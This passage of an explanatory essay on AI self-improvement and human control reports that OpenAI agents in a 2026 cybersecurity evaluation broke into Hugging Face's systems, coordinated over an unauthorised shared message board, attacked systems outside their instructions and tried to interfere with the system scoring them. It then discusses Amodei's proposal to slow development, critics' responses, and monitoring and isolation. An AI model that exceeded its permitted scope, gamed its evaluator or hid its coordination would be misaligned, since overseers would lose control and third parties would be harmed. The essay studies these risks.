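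This is again a result about all possible systems and changes. Developers could require a proof with each new version and refuse to run any version without one. Gumbau Mezquita regards such methods as sacrificing some generality, speed or exactness. That seems right, but people could still keep checking a self-improving system if they accepted slower or narrower improvement, though Vinge would expect their competitors not to accept those limits.

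### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised shared message board. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* adds that they attacked systems outside their instructions and tried to interfere with the system that evaluated their performance.

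The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation scored them, which is an ordinary aim that people can understand. The agents escaped human authority even though people could still understand much of what they did and at least some of their reasons.

Being able to understand the agents did not help in time, because OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers only about a week after the attack ended. A readable record protects people only if someone or a monitoring system reads it soon enough to act.

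The causes were harder to establish than the actions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions for a fuller inquiry, such as whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would reliably remove the cause. METR thought answering them could take weeks or months. An investigator may be able to explain what an agent was trying to do without knowing how its training made it willing to break the rules.

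The incident is only limited evidence about superintelligence. The agents were doing a hacking test, where attacking something was part of the task, and they still depended on computers that OpenAI could switch off. But people did lose control of agents they could still understand, which undermines the assumption that people are safe as long as they can understand their machines.

In the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?*, Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain points to the messages between the agents. Self-improvement creates what he calls "vertical" uncertainty, because later systems may differ from earlier ones. Communication creates "horizontal" uncertainty, because a group may behave in ways that testing one model alone would not reveal. Understanding each agent might therefore not be enough to understand what they would do together.

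Zittrain also thinks people might be unwilling to reverse course after building a superintelligence, even with a working off switch, because some would consider it immoral to refuse the advances it offered. He is more cautious about the claim that a superintelligence would outwit us "by definition", since that definition may assume the conclusion.

### What slowing down would buy

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI companies should slow the improvement of their models' capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He cited the Hugging Face attack as one reason. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that he wasn't asking for a halt. He thought "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the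 time for alignment, interpretability and testing.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators employee-like access so they could check its training and safety practices. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law required it. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, which Amodei expects to be much harder. Anthropic adopted the first step on its own, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

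In the earlier example of a team studying each generation of AI, accelerating growth first left the team behind on the fourth generation, which lasted about four months and took about five to study. Slowing that generation by a third would have been enough for the team to keep up. The tenth lasted less than two months and took more than 15 to study, so companies would have to slow it about ninefold. One delay helps people catch up, but if progress keeps accelerating, they need larger and larger delays to avoid falling behind again.

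Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call, but according to Outlook India he thought research was unlikely to slow, although companies could choose not to release what they developed. Withholding releases would protect the public from some misuse, but it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during an internal evaluation. It would also let the gap between the newest systems and people's understanding of them keep growing inside the companies.

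Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) followed in November. It proposed principles for legislation and argued that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that good practice and moderate caution can make the risks acceptably small. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence and thinks its efforts to stay at the front encourage other companies to race.

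People could use extra time to improve isolation, monitoring and shutdown methods, even if it didn't help them understand a superintelligence. Better isolation might have stopped the July attack without any better understanding of the agents.
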